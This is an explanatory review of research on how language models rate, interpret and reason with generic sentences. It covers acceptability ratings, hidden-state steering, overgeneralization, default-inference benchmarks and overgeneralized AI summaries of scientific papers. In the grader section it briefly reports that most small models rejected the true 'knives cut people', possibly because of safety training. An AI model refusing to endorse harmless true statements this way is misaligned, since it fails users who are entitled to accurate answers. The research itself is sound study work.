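| Rater | Prevalence and cue validity | Adding characteristic and striking | Adding accuracy and overreach | All six, natural sentences |
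|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37% | 51% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 49% | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 47% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 44% | 71% | 49% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 50% | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 10% | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 12% | 33% | 49% | 20% |

These percentages are somewhat inflated because they were calculated on the same ratings that the researchers used to fit the formulas. For GPT-4.1, prevalence and cue validity explain 18% of the variance in those ratings but only 7% for sentences held back from the fitting. Even with this inflation, the percentages for the reasoning models on natural sentences are low. Six plausible influences leave at least 80% of the variance unexplained in the two newest models.

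### Characteristic properties

On the feature sentences people had rated, eleven of the twelve models gave higher acceptability to sentences whose property they rated as characteristic, and nine did so on the natural sentences. These ratings help in a case where prevalence predicts the wrong judgment. Most Canadians are right-handed, but most of the larger models reject "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all the models rate right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

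It is less clear that every model can tell a characteristic property from a common one. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* tested this with 208 generics and a question about causes. People gave "airplanes have wings" an average truth rating of 2.9 out of 3, and 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". The same addition lowered the average for "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan call having wings a principled property of airplanes and having passengers a statistical one.

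All the models tracked prevalence. In six older ones, including BERT and GPT-2, the difference between principled and statistical properties largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for prevalence. The difference was barely detectable in GPT-3.5 (p = 0.04) and strong in GPT-4 (p < 0.00001).

Some of GPT-4's advantage may come from being asked a better question, though its size is the obvious explanation. The researchers put the "because" question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in words, 15 times per sentence. For the older models, they measured how similar the internal representation of "airplanes" was to that of "have wings", and there is no obvious way to express "because" in a similarity score.

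In the newer test, Abassy and colleagues asked every model the same question about sentences like "ducks lay eggs" and sentences like "cars have radios". After controlling for each model's prevalence ratings, they found that seven models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, rated the first kind as more characteristic. Llama-3.1-70B did not, although it has about ten times as many parameters as those two. The test used only twelve sentences of each kind, so a model that showed no difference here might show one on a longer list.

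### Striking properties

Every model identified carrying malaria as alarming, but this did little to make any of them accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". Strikingness had a weight near zero in most models, and where it had an effect, it more often lowered acceptability than raised it. Leslie's theory predicts that strikingness should matter more when the property is rare, but it did not.

People may not differ much from models here. In the experiment with invented aliens, Hermans and colleagues had excluded 64 people who rejected an easy logical inference in the practice round, though some of them may have thought it was a trick question. When the researchers dropped this criterion, danger did raise ratings overall, but the effect still came entirely from features that about half the aliens in a group had.

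### Judged accuracy

In almost every model, the accuracy rating it gave a sentence was the best single predictor of whether it accepted that sentence. On natural sentences, adding ratings of accuracy and overreach often doubled the variance explained. These two ratings also explained most of what the four psychological ratings did, so prevalence and the other three seem to affect acceptance largely by affecting whether the model judges the sentence true.

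The question "How factually accurate is this statement?" is close to "How acceptable is this sentence?", and the model answered both on the same scale. Similar answers to the two questions therefore don't show how the model decides that "ducks lay eggs" is accurate. The result also doesn't show that truth affects models' judgments more than people's, because nobody asked people the accuracy question.

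The two questions differ slightly, however. Models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had judged accurate, so their ratings allow for accurate statements that make poor generics, such as "humans are over three years old".

### Changing the hidden states

Correlations between ratings can't show which factors a model uses. Abassy and colleagues therefore altered the internal activations, or hidden states, of the six small models. They adapted a method from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), which found a direction in a model's hidden states that tracked people's birth years. Pushing a hidden state along that direction was more likely than a random push to change the model's answers about who was born first.

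For generics, the procedure had four steps:

1. **Record.** The model read the question about one factor, such as prevalence, for the natural feature sentences. The researchers saved the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the instruction about how to answer.
2. **Find a direction.** They used regression to find how the hidden states varied with the model's ratings of that factor when the other five factors stayed the same.
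3. **Push.** While the model read the acceptability question for 200 sentences, they added the direction to its hidden state at one layer: h ← h + αd, where h is the hidden state, d the direction and α the size of the push.
4. **Measure.** They recorded the change in the expected rating, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives +2 a probability of 0.6 and +3 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 2.4.

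As a control, they pushed the hidden states by the same amount in a random direction. The table gives the change in expected acceptability per unit of push.

| Model | Accuracy | Prevalence | Cue validity | Characteristic | Striking | Overreach | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.88 | 1.23 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 0.48 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
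| Mistral-7B | 2.07 | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.88 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.50 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.64 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.07 |

The overreach column is the most useful check. Most of the factor questions use the same scale as the acceptability question, so a direction might only represent "give a higher number", in which case pushing along it would raise acceptability whatever the factor. Pushing toward overreach lowered acceptability in all six models, as expected from the factor's meaning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the drop was only slightly larger than the drop from the random push.

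Accuracy's lead over the other factors should be discounted somewhat, because the figures come from the layer where accuracy had its largest effect, and the other factors may peak at different layers.

A push can also change a hidden state by more than the differences found between real sentences. To check for this, the researchers moved the hidden states of sentences in the bottom quarter for a factor to where top-quarter sentences lie along that factor's direction, then did the reverse. Swaps for accuracy shifted acceptability by 0.41 to 1.79 points in five models and had no clear effect in Gemma. Swaps for strikingness never shifted it by more than 0.07 points, so the effect of striking properties in the table seems to depend on unrealistically large pushes.

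### What the intervention establishes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if changing a hidden state changes a model's behavior, we can conclude that the change has that effect under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism behind the behavior or that the effect will carry over to new conditions. The experiment shows that moving these six models' hidden states along a "prevalence" direction raises the acceptability ratings they give to generics. This is a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the models normally work out prevalence and use it to judge the sentence.

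One reason for caution is that many directions can have the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue. For a small push along v, the change in a model's output is roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the hidden state. If some other direction w has no effect, so that Jw = 0, then:

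J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

Pushing along v + w therefore works as well as pushing along v, and we can't tell from the output which of the two the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to vectors for traits such as politeness in two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, and the outputs hardly changed. The added directions had a length of 1, which would be a minor change if the original vectors were much longer, so the algebra is more convincing than the experiment. In the random control for generics, a random push barely moves the acceptability rating, so adding one to the prevalence direction would presumably also leave its effect almost unchanged.

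### Using a model as a grader

Anyone using a model to grade generics should ask about truth and acceptability separately, because "acceptable" is ambiguous. The models' explanations sometimes cited correct grammar in a sentence's favor. Almost every model accepted "tables are 10 feet long", although half of them rated it inaccurate and people leaned toward rejecting it. People readily accept "knives cut people", and all six small models rated it accurate, but five of them rejected it, possibly because safety training makes them less likely to endorse blunt statements about harm. Sentences rated high on one question and low on the other are good candidates for human review.

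It also helps to ask more than one model. Averaging didn't always beat the best model. The six small models' average acceptability ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's, below Gemma's 0.83. But if a grader doesn't know in advance which model is best, averaging avoids the risk of picking the one with a correlation of 0.47. Disagreement between models about prevalence suggests that the facts need checking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

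A grader who can see a model's probabilities should use the expected rating as well as the written number. For prevalence, OLMo-3-7B wrote its most probable answer only 58% of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 95% of the time.

Models may agree with people less well on new generics than on famous examples. The 84 sentences come from published research, and a model's training data may include some of them alongside philosophers' verdicts. For instance, nearly all the models firmly reject "lions are male" and "ducks are female", as textbooks do, whereas people's average ratings of both sentences are close to zero. There are no human ratings for natural generics, so high acceptability there shows only that a model accepts the sentence.

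Abassy and colleagues tested only English sentences, with one wording for each question, and warn that the results may not hold for generics about social groups. The models already respond differently to the few sentences about people in the older set. They agree that most engineers are male but rate "engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. Each sentence appeared on its own, so the ratings can't show whether a model would judge a sentence such as "cats are black" differently depending on the conversation.

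## Testing what a model infers from a generic

Acceptability ratings show which generics a model accepts, but not what it infers from them. Inferring "all ducks lay eggs" from "ducks lay eggs" is a mistake, because drakes don't lay. But if a model is told only that Tweety is a bird, it can reasonably infer from "birds fly" that Tweety flies, though further information could show this to be wrong. Researchers have tested both inferences on people and language models.

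### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

People often accept a false sentence with "all" when the matching generic is true. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralization effect. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* (Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, 2011) measured it by asking 56 people online whether they agreed with 72 sentences, mixed in with simple factual ones. Each person saw a given property in only one form: with "all", with "some" or as a plain generic.

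| Type of property | Example | Agreed with the generic | Agreed with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, in nearly all members | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, in one sex only | Ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Merely common | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Striking | Sharks attack swimmers | 77% | 14% |

People wrongly accepted "all" sentences about characteristic properties, but they nearly always rejected "all cars have radios", so they weren't simply careless about the word "all". The result for tigers is hard to interpret, because some people may not know that stripeless tigers exist. The sentences about properties that only one sex has are better evidence, since most adults know that male ducks don't lay eggs.

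Leslie and her colleagues attribute the effect to the mind's default way of generalizing. They cite a related error found by Jönsson and Hampton, in which people judged "all ravens are black" more likely to be true than "all young jungle ravens are black" 46% of the time. This is an error because a single young jungle raven that wasn't black would make both sentences false. The judgment makes sense if people read the sentences as generics, since ravens could be black in general even if the young ones in the jungle were brown.

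### Other explanations of the effect

*A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect* lists four other possible causes and argues that together they probably explain the results. People may not know the facts. They may take "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or only the ducks that could lay eggs. The word "all" may also behave unusually for a universal quantifier.

Ignorance explains only a little of why people accept false "all" sentences. Leslie and colleagues gave 40 people the same sentences along with a knowledge test, which included false statements such as "male ducks lay eggs". Only 8% accepted that statement, though 33% believed that male kangaroos have pouches. The researchers dropped cardinals from the analysis because 73% thought that female cardinals are red. Among people who took the knowledge test last, 40% of answers about one-sex properties came from people who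 accepted the "all" sentence but knew that one sex lacks the property. Ignorance could explain another 10%. When the knowledge test came first, and so reminded people of the exceptions, the 40% fell to 19%.

People may also have only some ducks, or kinds of duck, in mind, which is harder to rule out. "All ducks lay eggs" is true if it means that every kind of duck lays eggs. It is also true if it means only females, and people often restrict "all" without saying so. To discourage such readings, Leslie and colleagues told 27 people that there were 431 million ducks in the world before asking about "all ducks". These people agreed with sentences about traits found in only one sex 30% of the time, compared with 51% in the original experiment. The researchers accept that the number may have removed some restricted readings, but suggest that it may also have made people think more carefully.

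They also asked 16 people to put the sentences in their own words. Only 1% of the paraphrases mentioned kinds or types, and 1.6% mentioned a subset such as females. These mentions were no more common among people who accepted the "all" sentences. But participants were told to keep as much of the original meaning as possible, and someone who silently leaves drakes out of "all ducks" has no particular reason to write "female".

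In a last experiment, 40 people compared "all ducks lay eggs" with a true alternative, either "some ducks don't lay eggs" or "only some ducks lay eggs". On a scale from 1 (the true sentence) to 6 (the "all" sentence), the average for one-sex properties was 3.56, almost exactly the middle. Answers clustered toward the two ends, so most people weren't undecided. This result doesn't rule out a silent restriction either, because if "ducks" means female ducks of laying age, "all ducks lay eggs" is true and "some ducks don't lay eggs" is false.

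None of these experiments tests whether "all" is an unusual quantifier. Comparing "all ducks lay eggs" with "every duck lays eggs" and "each duck lays eggs" would help, since all three make the same claim about individual ducks.

Whatever its cause, the effect is a problem for human grading. If a chatbot writes "all ducks lay eggs", a grader who knows that drakes don't may still accept it. Judging by the knowledge test, asking the grader to name an exception first should reduce this error.

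### Do models overgeneralize too?

In 2022, Ralethe and Buys looked for the same effect in masked language models, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, summarize the finding as overgeneralization from "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs". Allaway and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and object that the 2022 study also counted "some" as a sign of the effect. "Some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that predicts "some" hasn't overgeneralized.

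In a 2024 study, Allaway and colleagues asked three models separate yes-or-no questions about 1,000 animal generics. For "birds can fly", the questions covered "all birds can fly" and an exception such as "penguins cannot fly". A model overgeneralized if it accepted both. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 correctly rejected the "all" sentence and accepted the exception for about 71% of the generics. For about 2%, they accepted the "all" sentence and rejected the exceptions, possibly because they lacked knowledge of them. These cases made up about 7.5% of the "all" sentences they accepted, so they must have overgeneralized on roughly a quarter of the generics.

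The third model, a small version of Llama-2, hardly ever overgeneralized, but only because it handled the questions badly. For 40% of the generics, it accepted neither the "all" sentence nor the exception.

That quarter is not comparable with people's 51%, which covers only properties such as laying eggs. People accepted far fewer "all" sentences about common or striking properties. The models' sentences were a mixture, including "deer live in meadows" and "moose have winter coats".

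Allaway and colleagues also gave models a sentence with a gap, such as "___ birds can fly", and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill it. They counted a generic as overgeneralized if the list included "all" or "every". Across 10,488 generics, the share that met this criterion varied widely between models and was above 90% for one. This measure probably exaggerates overgeneralization, because anyone asked for five quantifiers is likely to list "all" along with "most", "many", "some" and "few", even without claiming that all birds can fly.

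The change in the models' answers after an exception is more informative. The researchers repeated the question with a sentence such as "however, penguins cannot fly" before the gap. GPT-4 then listed "all" or "every" for far fewer generics, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 listed them for more generics than before. GPT-4 was also better at filling the gap in other ways, producing 146 combinations of "only" with an adjective, such as "only female" and "only fertile", while the other two each produced fewer than 50. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having a wider range of suitable phrases.

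### Default inference

Inferring "Tweety flies" from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" is the textbook example of a default inference, which we withdraw if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Deductive logic doesn't allow this kind of withdrawal. If a conclusion φ follows deductively from some premises Γ, it still follows when we add any further premises Δ:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

Deductive reasoning is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. Reasoning that lacks this property is called nonmonotonic or defeasible. "Tweety flies" follows deductively from "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", so if we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we can reject the conclusion only by rejecting a premise. If we start from "birds fly" instead, we can drop the conclusion and keep the generic.

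Generics can also support conflicting conclusions. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. From "Quakers are pacifists" we might conclude that he was a pacifist, and from "Republicans are not pacifists" that he wasn't. In this example, known as the Nixon diamond, the accepted answer is to conclude nothing, because there is no more reason to apply one generic than the other. By contrast, "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly" because penguins are a kind of bird, which makes the generic about them more specific.

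People's default inferences don't always follow the rules of probability. Only female ducks lay eggs, so a duck named Quacky can't be more likely to lay eggs than to be female. Yet in an experiment that Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg published in 2012, people agreed more readily that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. They seem to have relied on which generic they accept ("ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female") rather than on how many ducks have each property.

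It also isn't obvious what someone *should* conclude about Quacky, because a person who knows that drakes don't lay eggs has little reason to expect eggs from an arbitrary duck, even though "ducks lay eggs" is true. A test of default inference is clearer with generics such as "dogs have tails", where nearly every member of the kind has the property.

### Sheep, horns and a Yeb

Allaway and colleagues tested inferences about individuals with made-up names, so that models couldn't rely on memorized facts. They gave each model premises such as "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep" and asked whether "a Yeb has horns" logically followed. Some versions added a step by stating that a Yeb is a bighorn sheep and that bighorn sheep are sheep. In half the questions, the premises also mentioned an exception, such as sheep whose horns had been removed for safety. The table shows how often each model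 answered "yes".

| Model | No exception mentioned | Exception mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% |

How well the models did depends on what "logically follow" means. If it means deduction, "no" is correct in both columns, because "sheep have horns" allows for hornless sheep. On that reading, the models did badly until they were given the exception. If it means default inference, "yes" is correct in both columns, because nothing suggests that the Yeb is one of the dehorned sheep. The models then did worse when the exception was included. Allaway and colleagues chose the wording to ask about deduction, and conclude that the models treated the generic as if it began with "all".

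They also give a charitable explanation for the drop. People normally mention something because it is relevant, so a reader could take the remark about dehorned sheep as a hint about the Yeb. In experiments by Elio and Pelletier, the choice and number of exceptions also affected people's conclusions.

The researchers also asked whether "a Yeb does *not* have horns" follows, and counted "no" as support for "a Yeb has horns". Including these answers makes their combined scores higher than the ones in the table. But they acknowledge that a model should also answer "no" if it recognizes that neither conclusion follows deductively. The "yes" answers are therefore easier to interpret.

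### Answers that change for no good reason

Leidinger and colleagues tested whether a model would still call a generic true after reading another sentence. Each conversation already contained a question about whether the generic was true, with the answer "yes". The researchers then added a sentence and repeated the question. They used three wordings of the question and took the majority answer.

The added sentence could be an exception ("penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("owls fly") or something unrelated ("lions have manes"). The researchers took about 650 generics from the collection in *Penguins Don't Fly* and kept only those that the tested model accepted without an added sentence. Another 260 pairs were abstract, such as "birds have property P" with "eagles do not have property P". All seven models were open and fairly small, including Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

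Exceptions lowered agreement in every model, and in four of them agreement on the abstract generics fell to zero. Leidinger and colleagues describe this drop as in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning, but it looks more like the opposite. As they say, people go on accepting "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a reasoner who took the generic to mean "all birds fly" would reject it. The abstract generics are a special case, because someone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has some reason to doubt that birds have it.

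The other added sentences give no reason to withdraw agreement. Supporting examples should leave agreement at 100%, yet it dropped significantly in all seven models, and on the abstract generics it fell below 10% in Mixtral. Unrelated sentences took agreement below 50% in four models on the everyday generics, and below 20% in five models on the abstract ones. Only OpenHermes, a model built on Mistral-7B, stayed above 85% on both sets. Some models even stopped agreeing with the true statement "stimulants can be used to treat ADHD".

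These results make the effect of exceptions difficult to measure. If "lions have manes" can turn a "yes" into a "no", then some of the drop after "penguins don't fly" may not be caused by the exception. Asking the same question again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. The researchers got similar results with another prompt format and with step-by-step reasoning, so the instability doesn't depend on a single prompt. A study that tests only exceptions, with no unrelated sentence for comparison, is weak evidence about how a model handles them.

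### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

The broadest test of default inference here is *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models problems based on 20 patterns from the literature on nonmonotonic logic. In a related study, Allaway and McKeown (2025) tested 12 models on five rules of default reasoning. These are some of the 20 patterns.

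| Premises | Conclusion | Should we infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes |
| Adults have driving licenses. Mary doesn't have one. | Mary isn't an adult. | Yes |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. | Tweety flies. | No |
| The Nixon diamond | Nixon is a pacifist. | No |
| Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy. | Yes |
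| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A isn't on the table. | B is on the table. | Yes |

The answers in the last column are those of experts, and ordinary people don't always agree with them. In studies that Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite, people often resisted default conclusions about an individual known to be an exception in some other way. For example, someone told that Fido has three legs might hesitate to conclude that he is hairy. A model with a low score therefore disagrees with the experts, but it doesn't necessarily reason worse than people do.

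For each pattern, the researchers wrote one example by hand, generated 19 more with Claude 2, and checked the generated ones. They also made matching versions about invented kinds, using sentences such as "zarpies live in the ocean". The models' results on the two versions were closely related, which suggests that the models were responding to the form of the argument and not just to familiar facts.

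On the 15 least controversial problem types, Claude 3 Opus scored highest at 96.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.0%. GPT-4 scored 93.5%, and the small open model Gemma 2 9B scored 92.7%, higher than the 27B version. Code Llama 34B scored lowest at 6.5%.

A program that always answers "yes" would score about 80%, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 problem types. This is a better baseline for these scores than the 50% guessing level that Kirkpatrick and Sterken use. Phi-2's 80.1% and Llama 2 Chat 13B's 79.9% are therefore no evidence that these models can reason with defaults, though scores above 90% are some evidence that a model can.

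Most of the worked examples had the answer "yes", so the same bias may help explain why the examples raised the scores of many weaker models. Llama 2 Chat 7B's score rose by 29 points.

Details that shouldn't matter also changed the results. Swapping the two premises in problems like "sparrows are birds, birds fly, so sparrows fly" raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%. Some rewordings of the problem about an exceptional block left the pattern of scores across the models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.99), but one produced a pattern with almost no correlation to the original (−0.05).

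### "Reasonable to infer" and "deductively follows"

A reasoner who understands generics should say that we can reasonably infer "Tweety flies" from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", but that it doesn't follow deductively. It does follow deductively if the first premise is "all birds fly". Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked about all three cases and reported the share of correct answers, averaged over the 28 models. The failure is easier to see if we convert these figures into the approximate share of "yes" answers.

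| Type of problem | Generic, "can we infer?" | Generic, "does it deductively follow?" | "All", "does it deductively follow?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tweety is a bird | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Mary has no driving license | 80% | 66% | 69% |
| Irrelevant fact about Tweety added | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Irrelevant generic about whales added | 73% | 70% | 65% |

On the Tweety problems, the models classified the conclusion as following deductively just as often from a generic as from a sentence with "all". If they had distinguished the two, the middle column would be close to zero. But the average can hide a few models that got it right, and the 28 models probably didn't all fail in the same way, given how much their scores on the main test differed.

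Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models either confuse the two kinds of inference or read generics as universal claims. As evidence, they report that models that did better on the "can we infer?" questions usually did worse on the matching questions about deduction from a generic. But a tendency to say "yes" would produce the same correlation, since "yes" is right for the first question and wrong for the second. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention this possibility for some of the patterns. The percentages in the table show that the models failed to separate the cases, but not why they failed.

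### Does step-by-step reasoning make it worse?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also told the models to think step by step and explain themselves before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 18.8.

The average makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Llama 2 Chat 13B, Llama 2 Chat 70B and Yi Chat 34B each lost between 33 and 42 points and together account for more than half of the total loss. Without them, the mean loss is under 6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score barely changed, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o improved from 78.2% to 95.7%. The best score with step-by-step reasoning was less than a point below the best score without it.

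To find out what went wrong, the researchers read incorrect answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They describe four types of error:

1. **Treating a generic as universal.** GPT-4 took "snerfs are happy" to imply that all snerfs are happy, whatever else is true of them.
2. **Confusing default inference with deduction.** Told that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird who doesn't and that Henry is another hummingbird, Gemini wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar. It still answered "no", because the conclusion could be false.
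3. **Relying too heavily on statistics.** A model rejects an acceptable generic because the property may not be common enough.
4. **Reasoning sensibly and then drawing the wrong conclusion.** Gemini called the step from "hummingbirds drink nectar" to "happy hummingbirds drink nectar" defeasible, which is correct, but treated this as a reason to reject it.

The types overlap, since Gemini's answer about Henry also fits the fourth. In another published example, GPT-4 correctly answered "no" to the question about snerfs, and only its explanation was wrong. Kirkpatrick and Sterken don't report how often each type occurred, so the list is more useful for interpreting a model's explanations than for predicting its mistakes.

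They offer two explanations for the losses. Spelling out the steps may push a model toward strict analysis where a quick judgment works better, as sometimes happens with people. Or the model's explanations may reveal a confusion about generics and default inference that one-word answers hide. GPT-4o's improvement counts against any simple version of the first explanation.

All 28 models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers recommend repeating the test on reasoning models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5. Telling an older chatbot to think step by step is very different from using a reasoning model, so the 11-point loss is a poor guide to current models.

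### Testing a current model

Readers can use the small test below to check how a particular model handles generics. It avoids some of the problems in these studies. Every row starts from the invented generic "zarpies swim", so the model can't answer from memory.

| Added information | Question | Answer | The opposite answer suggests that the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does it follow that all zarpies swim? | No | reads the generic as universal |
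| Sue is a zarpie. | Is it reasonable to expect that Sue swims? | Yes | demands certainty |
| Sue is a zarpie. | Is it certain that Sue swims? | No | reads the generic as universal |
| Sue and Tom are zarpies. Tom doesn't swim. | Is it reasonable to expect that Sue swims? | Yes | gives one exception too much weight |
| Sue is a blick. Blicks are zarpies that don't swim. | Is it reasonable to expect that Sue swims? | No | ignores the more specific generic |
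| Sue is a zarpie. Lions have manes. | Is it reasonable to expect that Sue swims? | Yes | reacts to irrelevant text |

Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always agrees gets only half of the questions right. The question about Tom is the most debatable, because exceptions also influence people's answers. A tester who wants a human standard should ask some people too. Each question should be asked in a new conversation, and the test should be repeated with several kinds, properties and wordings, since a single changed answer may reflect only a changed word.

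## Checking summaries of research for widened claims

Many people use chatbots to summarize scientific papers, and a summary can turn a result about the participants in one study into a generic. Suppose a trial reports that 62% of adults with advanced lung cancer who took a drug with their chemotherapy were alive after two years, compared with 54% of those who had chemotherapy alone. A chatbot summarizes this as "the drug improves survival".

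The summary leaves out which patients took part, what other treatment they had and how long the researchers followed them, so someone with early-stage cancer could easily think the summary applies to them. It also leaves out the size of the effect. Eight more patients in every hundred survived for two years, so the trial gives no reason to think most patients benefited. People take a generic to imply more than they require to accept it as true, so a reader may well assume the drug helps nearly everyone who takes it.

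### Counting widened claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models widen claims in this way. They looked for three types of claim about a study's results:

- generics, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- other claims in the present tense, which extend a result beyond the people studied at the time
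- action-guiding claims, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients" (CBT is a talking therapy)

They classed a text as generalized if it contained at least one of these, and as restricted otherwise. A model had widened a conclusion if the source was restricted and its summary was generalized.

Ten models wrote the 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from 100 articles in medical journals and 100 in general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized full medical articles that experts had also summarized in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Two coders classified the texts. A third, who didn't know where the summaries came from, classified 100 texts as a check, and agreement (κ) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

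Some models received only a simple request for a summary. Others also received the request with an instruction to work step by step and, separately, with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized. The table shows how many more of the summaries were generalized.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
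| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

The study's headline result, that three models overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from the last three rows. These figures count the conclusions a model widened minus those it narrowed. With the simple request, DeepSeek widened 29 and narrowed 3, for a net of 26. The figures also understate how often models widened a conclusion when they could, because only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions. LLaMA 3.3 widened 73 of those 80, or 91%.

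The Claude models had the lowest figures as a group, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarizing science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, a difference too small to be a reason to prefer one to the other.

### Odds ratios and temperature

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85 between the models' summaries and the experts'. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. With the simple request, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves, so the odds ratio is:

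(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.86 / 0.25 = 7.4

However, the summaries were only 65 / 20 = 3.25 times as likely to be generalized. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities can therefore exaggerate a difference. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but if 20% of the experts' summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries were, which is less than three times as many. The comparison also included no Claude models, so it can't show how the most cautious models compare with experts.

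Asking for accuracy made widened claims more likely in most models, with an odds ratio of 1.90 compared with the simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant. They tested only one way of asking for accuracy. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

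A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. The model gives each possible next word a score s, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model writes "improved" 60% of the time and "improves" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 the split is about 64 to 36, and at 0 the model always writes "improved".

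In the study, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. This may not hold for every model. If "improves" had been the more likely word in the example, the model would have produced it every time at a temperature of 0. Many chatbot apps also don't let users change the temperature.

### Whether a widened claim is a mistake

These results depend heavily on tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list how many summaries moved from the past to the present tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, that number equals the number of widened conclusions, so in practice tense alone decided whether a summary counted as widened. Their definition of a generic requires the present tense, which means that adding a generic to a past-tense abstract always changes the tense as well.

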